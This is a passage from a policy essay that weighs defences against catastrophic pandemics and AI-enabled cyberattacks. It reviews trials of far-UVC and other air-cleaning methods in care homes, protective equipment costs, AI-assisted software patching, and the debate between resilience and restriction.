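For the worst case, Esvelt proposes protecting the workers who provide food, water, power, law enforcement and healthcare, who he estimates make up just over a tenth of the US population. They would wear powered respirators that filter the air and leave most of the face visible. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, and that a good respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between one and six. Such equipment could stop a deadly epidemic from also causing hunger and blackouts, though it would not end the epidemic. As of 2022, nobody had developed a version that was cheap, comfortable and reliable enough. *Securing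 Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a later paper by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and others, again calls for trusted protective equipment, along with rapid medical research and healthier buildings.

### What lamps and filters have achieved

Far-UVC light kills germs in the air and on surfaces but barely penetrates skin or eyes, so the lamps can be used in occupied rooms. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested how well it prevents people from infecting one another. Trials in care homes have since begun to test this for both far-UVC and older methods of cleaning the air, and the results are much weaker than the laboratory evidence suggested.

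In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infections was 9 per cent lower with the devices on, with a plausible range from a 23 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. A later, unplanned analysis of the long-term trend found 12 per cent fewer infections. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 50 per cent reduction, which the main result makes unlikely.

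A British trial compared 48 nursing homes that had air purifiers with 47 that didn't, and found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter infections, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*. The review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a study of 81 nursing homes that added ultraviolet light to their air conditioning. COVID-19 cases fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

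The most encouraging figure for far-UVC lamps comes from the study with the weakest design. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared two Danish homes that had the lamps with ten that did not. The rate of hospital-treated infections was 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms. In the home that also had them in bedrooms, the rate was 31 per cent lower, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though more lamps should have helped more. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the first home cleaned its common rooms daily while the second cleaned them weekly. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that made the lamps.

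Blinded trials should give better evidence. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of 848 devices in 12 homes, in which hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in some devices so nobody can tell which ones work. *Far-UVC light devices in long-term care facilities to reduce infections* is the registry entry for a similar trial in Nova Scotia that uses placebo lights.

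Stronger lamps might do better. To clean the air between two people talking, Esvelt suggests an intensity about 800 times the average in the Danish common rooms. Eight hours at that level would give people 60 times the skin exposure that an American guideline allows. He hopes further research will show that such doses are safe, but he also suggests lamps that switch to full power only when they detect speech, a cough or a sneeze. That would require a sound sensor in every room. A sensor that only switched a lamp and stored nothing would not compromise anyone's privacy, but a networked microphone would be one of the indoor sensors that the High-tech Panopticon needs.

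### Repairing software before anyone breaks in

In 2026, OpenAI's tests of Astra and the intrusion at Hugging Face showed that AI can find and exploit software weaknesses, but not whether defenders are fixing those weaknesses faster than attackers can use them.

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, because developers can search their code before they release it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a widely available AI can find 990. If the developer fixes those first, attackers using the same AI find nothing. An attacker with a better AI that finds half of the remaining ten still has five ways in. Developers therefore need tools nearly as good as the attackers'. This supports giving defenders early access to a powerful model and not withholding it from them for long.

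His evidence is thin. It includes a falling trend in bug rates that he took from a survey by an AI research tool, and he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects some flaws to remain because programmers misunderstand what people want, or because companies would rather add features than make less important software safer. But he thinks these flaws needn't affect the systems that keep people alive.

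Even a perfect software fix doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. If 10 million machines need an update and 95 per cent receive it within a month, half a million are still exposed. Hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that is hard to update, so they also need backups and a way to operate by hand. These measures don't require anyone to read users' files or messages.

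### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. If they are right, drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

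One reason to favour resilience is that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations concentrates power in them. Buterin worries that if one developer were made dominant and its AI turned out to be hostile, everyone else would have no protection. He therefore sees danger in opposing open-weight models in general, since defenders need capable AI too. But he also wants to slow superintelligence development, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, so resilience and restriction can be combined.

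Slow adoption is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If hospitals and builders take decades to adopt new technology, they may take decades to install the protections it offers. A terrorist doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy, because one working laboratory may be enough for an attack. Their argument is strongest for attacks that only a large organisation could carry out, since that organisation would face the same delays as everyone else.

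Bostrom's main objection is that some attacks may have no adequate defence. Protection may be much harder to invent than the weapon, or attackers may keep the advantage even at what he calls technological maturity, when humanity has nearly all the abilities it could ever develop. Clean air and vaccines would not protect anyone from the home-made nuclear bomb he imagines, and he thinks protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible. This is a good reason not to rely on hardening alone, but no reason to neglect it for germs and computer attacks, where defences are possible.

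### The price and the wait

Esvelt's 2022 estimates put the cost of most of these defences far below that of the High-tech Panopticon, about $1.1 trillion a year on Bostrom's assumptions.

| Defence | Estimated cost | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry | Under $1 billion a year | Building a network and sharing results |
| Basic monitoring of air-travel hubs worldwide | As little as tens of millions of dollars a year | International cooperation |
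| Protective equipment for essential workers | Under $300 per person | Developing, making and storing the equipment |
| Far-UVC lamps | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Safety research, trials and cheaper lamps |

If the $300 is for each worker equipped, supplying a seventh of the world's population would cost about $340 billion. That is less than a third of what the Panopticon would cost in one year, although the equipment would eventually need replacing.

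Unlike the other measures, lamps are expensive. Esvelt estimates that common infections in the United States cost about $2,000 per worker each year, and hopes employers will buy lamps to reduce that cost. If each worker has ten square metres of space, lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker per year. The Australian trial found that lamps prevented roughly a tenth of infections, which would save only $200. Lamps would need to become five to ten times cheaper, or far more effective, before employers had a financial reason to install them. Even then, poor countries might have to wait longer for lamps, and a germ released there could still kill millions and spread to the rest of the world.

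The delays matter because Bostrom imagines a dangerous discovery that gives the world only days to respond. Only equipment already in place would work in that time. It would also reduce harm from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, where there is no plotter for surveillance to find. For the years before the equipment is ready, Esvelt wants intelligence agencies to watch extremists who might welcome mass death, especially their contacts with people who have the skills to make a virus. This would be targeted surveillance, provided the agencies had real evidence about the people they watched and did not treat everyone with radical opinions as a suspect.

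### The four questions

| Question | Wastewater sequencing | Clean air and protective equipment | Fast vaccines | AI-assisted software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which threats does it stop? | None directly, but it gives early warning of spreading germs | Mainly airborne germs, including unknown ones | Germs that a vaccine can target | Attacks that depend on flaws defenders can find and fix |
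| Who learns what about whom? | Health agencies learn which germs are spreading, and about individuals only if they sample small groups or keep human DNA | Nobody, unless the lamps have networked sensors | Health services learn who has had the vaccine | Developers learn about their own code |
| How easily can someone turn it to repression? | With difficulty, unless the agency changes what it samples and keeps | With difficulty, though a government could deny equipment to a disfavoured group | A government could withhold vaccines or misuse the records | With difficulty, though an official could keep a flaw secret in order to spy |
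| How does it fail? | Late detection, false alarms or no response | Weak effects, high cost or people who don't use it | The germ spreads faster than the vaccine or resists it | Attackers have better tools, or owners don't install repairs |
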